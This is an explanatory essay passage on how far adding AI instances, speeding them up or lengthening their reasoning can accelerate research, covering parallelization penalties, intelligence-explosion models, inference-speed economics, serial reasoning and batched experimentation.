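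According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 63% of the results are full solutions, which cover just under 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% settle special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing, which the paper converts very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If failed attempts used no more tokens than successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together used at most 80 billion, well below the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes alone.

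Discovery therefore doesn't always need a team. Work on such a list is mostly pooled, in Thompson's sense, so a developer could still give each of thousands of instances its own problem. One exception is the paper on whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, because its proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

The October release also doesn't show that Navier–Stokes needed 10,000 agents. The single agents solved the problems that suited them best out of a long list, whereas the Navier–Stokes team had to solve one particular problem. One agent working for longer might also have solved it. The release also includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros in a certain region. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that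 it required far more than three hours of computing, but either a large team or one agent on a long run could have used that much.

Extra agents are more predictably useful in formalization than they were in the Navier–Stokes run. Once the team has the right intermediate statements, each new agent can take one and prove it, and Lean will reject any incorrect proof. In the Navier–Stokes run, many agents explored approaches that might lead nowhere, and the researchers could redirect them to something better only after one group had found something useful. The extra agents improved the odds that some group would find it, but we can't tell by how much, because OpenAI didn't report a smaller team's attempt at the same problem.

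The tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would have been enough for 6,500 to 130,000 single-agent attempts at the October rate. Even the lower figure exceeds the number of problems on OpenAI's list. A developer with that much computing power could soon run out of well-known open problems that one agent can solve in three hours, and would then have to use its remaining agents on problems that take longer.

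## Does research go faster in proportion to the number of AI researchers?

AI research is an obvious use for instances that have run out of easier problems. If many ordinary instances could build smarter successors, as Bostrom suggested, the limits on what the original instances can do directly would matter much less. How soon that could happen depends on how much research speeds up when a developer adds researchers.

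### A formula for new ideas

Economists often describe the pace of research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the *parallelization penalty*. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, the speed less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. With λ = 0.4, fifty times as many researchers make progress 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as fast, and a million times as many make progress about 250 times as fast.

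The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Past discoveries can speed up later work, as a better programming language does, or they can leave only the harder ideas to find. If φ is 0.5, quadrupling the level of technology only doubles its rate of increase, dA/dt, so its percentage growth rate halves. Whenever φ is below 1, a field needs more and more researchers to keep growing at the same percentage rate.

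The equation sets no upper limit on the speed of research. Even with λ = 0.4, a field could progress a thousand times as fast if it had about 32 million times as many researchers. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, there is a maximum speedup, however many workers are added.

### Why the exponent is so uncertain

Economists can't work out λ from a history of steady growth. If the number of researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, the equation implies that technology will eventually grow at λ/(1 − φ) times that rate. If a field's technology has grown twice as fast as its workforce, that fits both λ = 1 with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.8. But if the number of researchers rose fiftyfold tomorrow, progress would go fifty times as fast under the first pair of values and only about five times as fast under the second. To tell them apart, economists would need to see a sudden, very large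 change in the number of researchers while little else changed, and such events are rare.

People debating the future of AI research tend to treat 0.4 as about the lowest plausible exponent, a figure that seems to come from studies of software engineering. The team studies described earlier can be put on the same scale, though none of them measured discoveries. In Gote and colleagues' data, doubling a software team raised its output by 40% to 56%, an exponent of 0.49 to 0.64. Ord's rule for AI agents gives 0.48 to 0.70. Sornette's software projects, where output grew faster than the team, would give 1.33.

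### When AI researchers improve AI

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that huge numbers of AI researchers could set off runaway progress. It considers a scenario in which AI can do every task in AI software research while hardware stays fixed. The hardware that trained such a system could probably run millions of copies of it. Forethought guesses that, with these copies doing the research, AI software might double in efficiency every one or two months instead of about every six. The same hardware could then run more copies, which would improve the software again.

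Its toy model starts with one AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two AIs. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the two AIs write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and four AIs then write the following 4.5 papers in about 1.1 months. Progress in the model becomes infinitely fast after eight months, although in reality physical limits would intervene first. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

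The number of AIs doubles each time, so progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two. To estimate whether real research would accelerate, Forethought uses r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For computer vision, the median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. On balance, these figures suggest acceleration. However, they use the number of researchers in a field as a rough measure of research effort, and the vision figure concerns the efficiency of training models rather than running them.

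A low λ doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because a field that has grown quickly despite a low λ must have a high φ. In the example with two pairs of values, r is 2 for both pairs. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before when λ = 1, and 87% as long when λ = 0.4. The penalty therefore makes the acceleration gentler, and also greatly reduces the initial jump from adding so many researchers.

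### A ceiling on how many researchers can help

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks the standard equation goes wrong when the number of researchers is enormous. He points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

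He therefore adds *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever lets researchers divide their work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating a team of AI agents. At any moment, this technology can support only a limited amount of useful research effort, and effort beyond that limit adds nothing. In the equation, L becomes the number of researchers available or the number who can usefully work at once, whichever is smaller.

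The ceiling can rise as technology improves, so the outcome depends on how quickly it rises. Forethought's toy model can illustrate Trammell's three cases. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and the ceiling starts at one AI.

| Growth in the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 2, 1.5, 1.1… | Runs away after 8 months |
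| 1.75 times | 2, 1.7, 1.5… | Runs away after 14 months |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2, 2… | Steady exponential growth |

If the ceiling on how many AIs can work usefully doubles each time, it keeps up with the supply of AIs and changes nothing. If it rises by a factor of 1.75, some AIs have nothing useful to do, but the ceiling still rises faster than the work gets harder, so progress still accelerates, though more slowly. If it rises by a factor of 1.5, it only keeps pace with the difficulty of the work. Automation might still make research much faster than it is today, but research wouldn't keep accelerating. If the ceiling rose more slowly than that, each doubling would take longer than the last.

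Forethought's estimates of r therefore can't show on their own whether an explosion would happen. Neither model would predict one if software had improved more slowly than research effort grew. But most of the estimates suggest that software has improved faster, and in that case the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling grows, which hardly anyone has studied. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past research provides little evidence about the ceiling. He expects automation to accelerate innovation greatly and doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for instance if each AI gets better at judging which ideas to pursue.

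### Why a training run takes time

Trammell sees two bottlenecks in AI research. One is that experiments have *serial depth*, meaning that some of their calculations must wait for earlier ones. Training a model is a long series of small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and each adjustment starts from the values the last one left. A run of a million adjustments at two seconds each takes 23 days. Faster chips would shorten the run. With a thousand times as many chips of the same speed, a developer could do a thousand such runs at once, but each would still take 23 days. The developer could instead use the extra chips to learn from more examples at each adjustment, which reduces the number of adjustments needed, but only up to a point.

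Nobody can avoid this wait by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters had only two settings, storing all the combinations would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Forethought accepts that training runs lasting months would slow an intelligence explosion, but expects better methods to shorten them. A developer who halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model could finish in about half the time. Developers today often use such savings to train a more capable model instead, which leaves the run no shorter.

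The other bottleneck is coordinating the thinking. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and decide who should pursue which idea. Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to raise the ceiling sharply, since new instances can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs. But today's instances also share their biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but that too would take research.

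Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. But progress also slows when the easy improvements run out. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing a hundred agents working for one day with ten agents working for ten days. Both groups would put in the same labour and face the same supply of ideas, so any difference would come from working in parallel. Each agent would need the same access to chips in both groups, or the result might reflect a shortage of chips.

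The history of improvements to NanoGPT could also help answer this question. If past improvements work independently of one another, many agents could have found them at the same time. If one improvement helps only after another is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order.

### More speed without more ability?

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that large numbers of agents will produce the discoveries a self-improvement loop needs. He accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but finds that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains, and the gap becomes enormous when he extrapolates to a billion agents. He doubts that even billions of today's AI models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In an earlier essay, *Where's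 the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

His most striking figures come from inside OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If we treat tokens as researchers and experiments as progress, λ is about 0.1, far below the lowest value in the debate. But an agent can spend tokens on fixing infrastructure or watching an experiment run, and a well-chosen experiment can be worth many careless ones. Experiments also need their own computing power, so their number may stay low even if the agents work together perfectly.

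Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the diminishing returns may change. A breakthrough in how well agents divide a problem among themselves would weaken his case considerably, although he suspects that the structure of machine learning problems may prevent one. He also treats newly released data from Anthropic as a natural test of his predictions.

Park and colleagues' teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could, which is some evidence against a strict version of Naam's view. Speed might also be enough to keep the loop going for a while if AI research consists mostly of problems that one instance could solve given time. Naam's argument is strongest if further progress needs new concepts that no instance can reach alone.

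### What the AI companies have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organization. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents may not account for all of the increase. It also expects overall progress to rise less than these measures of activity.

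People still did much of the coordinating work. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) read the new charts as showing that researchers' use of tokens and coding tools had risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off.

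While some tasks still need people, adding agents runs into a limit that has nothing to do with how well agents work together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for it. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then L people with unlimited computing power can do at most as much research as

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

people could without AI. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about ten times the output of the human staff when σ is close to zero and a hundred times when σ is 0.5. With σ close to zero, this is Amdahl's law again, with people as the part that can't be shared.

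Google's experience fits the idea that people are still a bottleneck. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements may be right, since AI's contribution could have grown in the weeks between them, or it could have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

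The main evidence of a real acceleration comes from Anthropic, which METR, an outside evaluation group, spent eleven weeks examining. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

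Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measurement also relies on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, whereas day-to-day research is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) finds that the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time is 33 times longer when extrapolated from benchmarks than it is inside OpenAI.

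Even if METR is right about the pace, we can't infer λ from its finding. Anthropic's models became more capable over the same period, so better agents, rather than more of them, could account for most of the acceleration.

### Too few chips, or too many steps?

OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. A chip shortage can look just like a limit on parallel work, because adding agents doesn't help in either case, but the remedies are different. Suppose a lab has 10,000 ideas to test, each test takes a week, and its chips can run 100 tests at a time. Testing all the ideas takes 100 weeks. Ten times as many chips would cut that to ten weeks, and enough chips to run every test at once would cut it to one.

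Suppose the lab wants an improvement that takes ten rounds of week-long tests, each based on the results of the round before. The work will take at least ten weeks, no matter how many chips the lab buys. Agents could shorten the wait only by finding a quicker test or a way to skip a round.

Extra agents can also worsen a chip shortage, since they run on the same kind of hardware as the experiments. A developer with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between running agents and running experiments. The best use of a million instances might be to spend longer choosing experiments, so that the developer learns more from each one.

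OpenAI's researchers seem to have been short of chips. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for those chips. One week at one company is too little evidence to tell how much faster research would have gone with more chips.

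### A year's research in a week

If chips are the bottleneck, millions of AI researchers might add very little. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project devised a thought experiment in 2025 to test this. They imagined a "slow" company that has one week to do research instead of a year, with fewer and less able staff. It gets the same total computing time as an ordinary company, so it has about fifty times as many chips during that week. If computing power were all that mattered, the slow company would do about as well in a week as the ordinary one does in a year, but most people would expect it to do much worse.

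By the same reasoning, an automated company with fifty times as many researchers, each working fifty times as fast, should do much better than an ordinary company. Each of its researchers would have fifty years of working time per calendar year, and the company would have the same total computing time for experiments as the ordinary one.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt that computing power alone determines how fast research goes. But slower thinking may delay a project far more than faster thinking speeds it up. Suppose half the time in a project goes on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. If people thought fifty times more slowly, the project would take about 25 times as long. If they thought fifty times faster, it would still take about half as long as before, because the wait for experiments would be no shorter. Companies may well be close to such a balance, since they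 have reason to hire people and buy chips until neither is much scarcer than the other.

The automated company also gains more from its researchers' speed than from their number. With λ = 0.4, having fifty times as many researchers speeds up research about as much as making the original staff think five times faster, and each AI researcher thinks fifty times faster.

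## Can faster or longer thinking by one instance do what more instances cannot?

In Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment, an automated company gained more from having faster researchers than from having more of them. When each step in a chain of thought depends on the one before, a developer can shorten the wait by making each step faster, or by finding a method or training a better model that needs fewer steps. It can also let the instance skip steps by recalling a known result, as a mathematician cites a theorem instead of proving it again. A larger team of instances might help find the better method, but it doesn't speed up the chain itself.

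### Why one instance can't write faster on more chips

A language model can process a long prompt all at once because every word of it already exists. It writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. For each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Many instances can share one reading, and on NVIDIA's H100 chip the number can reach about 300 before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. A chip serving one instance would take just as long per token as a chip serving 300, and would produce about a three-hundredth as much text.

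To speed up an instance, a provider spreads the parameters over more chips, so that each has less to read. The chips must then combine their results, about four times in every layer of the model. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out the effect on speed. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, his simplest version gives this time for G chips:

milliseconds per token = 0.64 × (√G − 1) + 42.4 / G

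The term with the square root is the time spent combining results, and 42.4 / G is the time spent reading memory.

| Chips | Combining results | Reading memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |

A model runs hardly any faster on a hundred chips than on eight, and 26 is the best number even for a provider who doesn't care about cost. Doubling the speed of the memory would cut the time per token by only about 20%. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many parameters runs at half the speed, so a developer may have to choose between a smarter instance and a faster one.

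Erdil's fuller model also counts the traffic between chips, which grows with the number of instances they serve. It shows that the last gains in speed require many more chips per instance. Eight H100s can run 58 instances of Llama 3.1 405B, a larger language model, at 61 tokens per second each. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens per second, which takes 48 chips running a single instance. The same 48 chips could instead run 348 instances at half that speed. Both speeds assume that a small model drafts the next few tokens for the large one to check, which can halve the time per token.

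### How fast instances run now

Newer hardware has raised the limit considerably.

| Model | Service or hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's standard service | 45 to 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras chips | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras chips | 981 |
| Gemma 4 31B | NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 |

The Astra speeds come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for Sol come from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which reports a gain of up to 14 times over standard processing. VentureBeat reports that Kimi, a model with a trillion parameters, ran nearly seven times as fast as it did on ordinary cloud chips. Gemma is far smaller, with 31 billion parameters. NVIDIA says its system schedules every transfer between its 256 chips before the work starts, which removes much of the delay in combining results. StorageReview cautions that NVIDIA measured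 a private system before release, while its competitors' figures came from services open to customers.

An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute, or roughly five tokens per second, and types perhaps 40 words a minute, or roughly one token per second. Astra therefore writes about nine times as fast as a person reads. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks the equivalent of 240,000 tokens per working day, or about eight per second. By that measure, Sol on Cerebras chips thinks 90 times as fast as a person, near the top of Amodei's range of 10 to 100.

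The comparison leaves out how many tokens a problem takes. An engineer may see at a glance that a bridge design is wrong, while a model writes several pages to reach the same conclusion. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at its highest effort setting and 6.6 minutes at medium effort, though it writes at about the same speed in both settings. Instances also have to wait for programs and experiments to run. OpenAI's researchers often used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. With the faster service, OpenAI sees them getting through several rounds in a working day, which is a smaller change than the 14-fold speed-up in writing.

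### Depth that width can't replace

Speed gets an instance to the same answer sooner, while a longer chain of thought may get it to an answer that a short one can't reach. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that this is true of many problems in reasoning, decision making and simulation, and that extra parallel computing is not enough for them. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many of an easy puzzle's blanks independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. A set of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy set.

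Their argument is about how many steps a model can take in sequence. A model with 96 layers takes 96 steps to produce a token, however wide the layers are. If it must answer immediately, it has only those 96 steps. If it first writes 32,768 tokens of reasoning, it has about 3.1 million.

A wider model can sometimes make up for missing steps by memorizing more, but the amount it must memorize grows exponentially with the number of steps it skips. Suppose someone shuffles five cups ten times, and each shuffle is one of the 120 possible rearrangements. A worker can follow the cups one shuffle at a time. To give the final order in a single step, the worker must have memorized the result of every possible sequence. There are 14,400 sequences of two shuffles, 1.7 million of three and about 6 × 10^20 of ten. Memorization can therefore replace a few steps at a time, or a long sequence seen before,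 but not a long new one.

A team could still finish the cup problem in four rounds by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs. Liu and colleagues think there is no such shortcut in general for predicting the motion of many colliding bodies, planning a long series of decisions or answering mathematical questions.

The hypothesis depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in P are inherently sequential. It also concerns the hardest cases of each problem, and Liu and colleagues accept that practical cases may be easier to divide, or that an approximate answer may be good enough. The hypothesis doesn't favour one instance over a thousand if all of them can think for as long as they like, because a thousand instances writing 32,768 tokens each can take as many sequential steps as one instance writing that many. The argument for a single long chain applies when a developer has a fixed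 amount of computing and must choose between a longer chain and more instances.

### One long chain or many short ones?

Several experiments have compared longer sequential reasoning with independent parallel attempts, giving both the same number of tokens. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three sets of hard reasoning problems. Chains that built on earlier attempts beat a vote among independent chains in 95.6% of the configurations, and improved accuracy by up to 46.7%. Liu and colleagues cite similar results from four sets of mathematics problems and a test of PhD-level science, where voting levelled off while longer chains kept improving.

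*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same pattern on long step-by-step tasks. It compared letting Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, reason before answering with using the same number of tokens to vote among quick answers. Voting helped only slightly, and much less than reasoning.

Longer thinking by one instance can help where more instances do not, partly because voting and repeated sampling depend on the model already having a fair chance of success. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more computing. A longer chain of thought can raise the chance of success on a single try.

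But more thinking doesn't always help. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave models 16,000 tokens per problem. Several independent chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain prolonged by telling the model to wait and think more, and about 47% more accurate than one forced to an exact length. Pushing a model past the point where it would have stopped can make it abandon a correct answer. Sharma and Chopra's chains revised complete attempts, which may explain much of the disagreement between the two results. OpenAI's single agents solved hundreds of open problems in October 2026, which suggests that newer models can make good use of a long attempt.

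These comparisons slightly favor long chains, because the later tokens of a long chain take more chip time to produce. The chips must read a stored record of everything written so far to produce each token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil puts that record at 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens. Ten chains of 10,000 tokens would each end with a record a tenth as large. The accuracy figures also don't reflect that the short chains can run at the same time and finish in a tenth of the time.

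The best choice probably varies by subject. Earlier comparisons don't show users which method to choose for a given kind of task, according to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026). The paper sets out a test on 350 tasks in four fields, with budgets of one, two and four times what a single answer uses.

### A plan with 10,000 dependent steps

Suppose a plan needs 10,000 steps of reasoning, each of which depends on the last and takes 500 tokens to write. One instance would need 27.8 hours to write these five million tokens at 50 tokens per second, or an hour and 51 minutes at 750. A million instances running at 50 tokens per second each would still need 27.8 hours.

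The other two ways of shortening a chain also work here. If a better model needs only 250 tokens per step, the slow instance finishes in 13.9 hours. If the instance can instead recall the results of 2,000 steps from earlier plans, it finishes in 22.2 hours. All three ways together would cut the time to under 45 minutes. But the plan would still depend on a single run, which one mistake could spoil. If each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, the whole plan has a 37% chance of being right.

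Extra instances can help with that. If three instances work out each step at the same time and use the majority answer, the chance of a perfect plan rises to about 99.97%, provided their mistakes are independent. This takes almost no extra time. Increasing the number of instances from three to a thousand would add almost no further benefit.

Five million tokens is also five times what GPT-6 Astra can hold in its context. An instance would have to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary several times, with the same risk of losing details as in Ought's relay.

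### What to buy with a fixed budget

Providers' prices give a rough idea of what speed costs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. At full speed, an hour of one fast instance therefore costs as much as an hour of five ordinary ones. Willison (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same gain in speed on Claude Opus 4.6 came at six times the price, which made one fast instance as expensive as fifteen ordinary ones. Prices may not match what the provider gives up in computing power, but they are what a customer pays when choosing between one fast instance and several ordinary ones.

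By Amdahl's law, five instances finish a job 2.5 times as fast as one if they can share exactly 75% of the work. If they can share less, a single instance running 2.5 times as fast is better value. The ministry's battery plan is just below that threshold, at 73%. Five ordinary instances would finish it in 37.2 hours, and one fast instance would finish it in 36.

| Type of task | Best use of fixed hardware |
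|---|---|
| Many separate items, such as contracts to read or programs to check for security holes | As many instances as possible, at the cheapest speed |
| A long chain of dependent steps | The fastest instance available, with a few others checking each step |
| A problem the model sometimes solves, with a reliable way to check answers | Many independent attempts |
| A problem the model almost never solves in a short attempt | A few long attempts that build on one another |

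A developer who owns the chips can also change how they are used partway through a job. Suppose the ministry has the 48 H100s from Erdil's example, and its hours of work are based on an instance writing 61 tokens per second. With 348 instances throughout, the reading takes eleven minutes, but most of the instances then have nothing to do, and the whole plan takes 25.2 hours. One instance at double speed takes 45 hours, most of it spent reading. If the ministry uses all 348 instances to read and merge the notes, and gives every chip to one fast instance for the other steps, the plan takes 13.2 hours.

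## How much time do experiments and operations take however many planners there are?

The 13.2-hour plan leaves out the 30-day trial of the substitute material. If the material degrades, the chemists have to change the recipe and run another trial. A *round* is one cycle of acting, waiting for the result and using it to choose the next action. The total wait is the number of rounds times the length of each, so four trials take 120 days. If extra instances help the chemists find a good recipe in two trials instead of four, the ministry saves 60 days.

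### Twenty tests in one day

Some searches need only one round of tests. Suppose one of 1,048,576 samples of battery powder is contaminated. A laboratory can mix powder from many samples and test the mixture to learn whether it contains the bad one. One way to find the bad sample is to test a mixture of half the samples, then a mixture of half of those that could still be contaminated, and so on. Since 1,048,576 is 2 to the power 20, this takes 20 tests, or 20 days at one test per day.

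The laboratory can also run all 20 tests on the first day, because none of the mixtures has to depend on an earlier result. It gives each sample a different label of 20 ones and zeros. The first mixture contains every sample whose label has a 1 in first place, the second contains every sample with a 1 in second place, and so on. With eight samples and three-digit labels, if the first and third mixtures test positive and the second does not, the bad sample is the one labeled 101.

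According to *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018), finding a small number k of bad items among p takes a minimum of about k log₂(p/k) tests. That holds whether the laboratory plans every test in advance or chooses each one after seeing the last result. A hundred bad samples would take about 1,340 tests. The simple labels no longer work, though, because if samples 100 and 001 are both bad, the results again point to 101, which is clean. The laboratory therefore needs a more elaborate set of mixtures. *Optimal group testing* (2019) shows that for very large collections, two rounds are enough to achieve the minimum number of tests.

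### When each result decides the next test

The laboratory could list all its suspects at the start, but a chemist who improves a molecule step by step can't list the versions to test in advance, because each one builds on the best so far. Suppose there are ten possible changes at each step. The chemist makes all ten versions, tests them for a month and keeps the best. After eight months and 80 molecules, the final version contains eight changes.

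The chemist could save time by preparing for several results at once, as the ministry did when it drafted offers for each answer the foreign minister might give. That means making every combination of two or more changes before testing any of them.

| Changes per round | Rounds | Molecules to make | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 20,000 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 100,000,000 | 1 |

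Halving the wait from eight months to four takes five times as many molecules, but halving it from two months to one takes 5,000 times as many. A million instances could design a hundred molecules each, but a laboratory would still have to make them.

### How few rounds are enough?

Doctors face a similar choice in clinical trials, because they treat patients in batches and learn from each batch before planning the next. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, worked out how much is lost by learning in a few large steps instead of after every patient. In their method, half of each batch gets one treatment and half gets the other. Once one treatment is clearly better, all later patients get it. If neither is clearly better before the last batch, everyone in that batch gets the treatment with the higher average result so far.

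They measured *regret*, the total benefit that patients miss because some of them get the worse treatment. With T patients and M batches, the regret in the worst case grows roughly as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table applies this to a million patients, leaving out constants and some slowly growing factors, so only the comparison between rows means anything.

| Batches | Regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
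| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,680 |
| 4 | 1,580 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| A new decision after every patient | 1,000 |

Going from one batch to two cuts the regret by 99%, while going from four to five cuts it by about a fifth. In the worst case, no method with the same number of batches can do much better than the one Perchet and colleagues propose. They give the example of a study that checks patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after treatment. Their method would take a year and a half, while a standard method that learns almost continuously could need 56 batches, or 28 years. In their simulations the standard method usually had somewhat lower regret, but their method with five batches sometimes did better than the standard method with about fifty.

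The result assumes that the doctors know from the start which two treatments they are comparing and how many patients they will treat in total, that each treatment's average effect stays the same, and that one patient's result doesn't affect another's. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends it to any number of treatments. Doctors need more batches, about a dozen for a million patients, if they want nearly the lowest possible regret for every size of difference between the treatments, not just in the worst case.

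The chemist's search doesn't meet these conditions, because the second month's molecules don't exist until the first month's results are in. A contest with an opponent doesn't meet them either. A tactic that worked in the first round may fail in the second because the other side has seen it.

### Nature, equipment and procedure

Rounds vary enormously in length. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the good that AI might do, gives rough times for biology. University rules also cause delays. Blekhman reports in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that approvals for research on people and animals take many months, as do agreements to share data. The table adds two examples from outside biology.

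| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Growing cells or waiting for chemical reactions | sometimes days or weeks |
| Animal experiments | months or more |
| Human experiments | often years, and decades for long-term outcomes |
| Approvals and data agreements | many months |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona, from the start of building in 2021 to large-scale production in 2024 | more than three years |
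| Moving about half a million American troops to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991 | about six months |

Each wait is due partly to physical limits, partly to a shortage of equipment and partly to human procedure. The move to the Gulf was slow because ships take weeks to sail there, the United States had a limited number of them, and Saudi Arabia had to agree to the troops' arrival. More ships would have shortened the move as a whole, but each voyage would have taken just as long. The Saudi government could have agreed within an hour or withheld its agreement for a year.

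Extra instances can reduce equipment delays by scheduling its use better, and procedural delays by filling in the forms, though an ethics committee still has to read the forms and decide. Good ideas can also shorten waits that seem to be set by nature. Amodei blames much of the slowness of drug trials on drugs that barely work, since a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. A trial would show sooner that a much better drug works. He also thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary time.

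### Building before the results are in

Two American crash programmes show how much time a government can save when money hardly matters. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's science information office, a May 1942 review of the atomic bomb project found that none of the four ways to make the explosive material was clearly ahead. Three separated the rare type of uranium that a bomb needs, using gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnets. The fourth made plutonium in a reactor. The project's leaders pursued all four as fast as possible.

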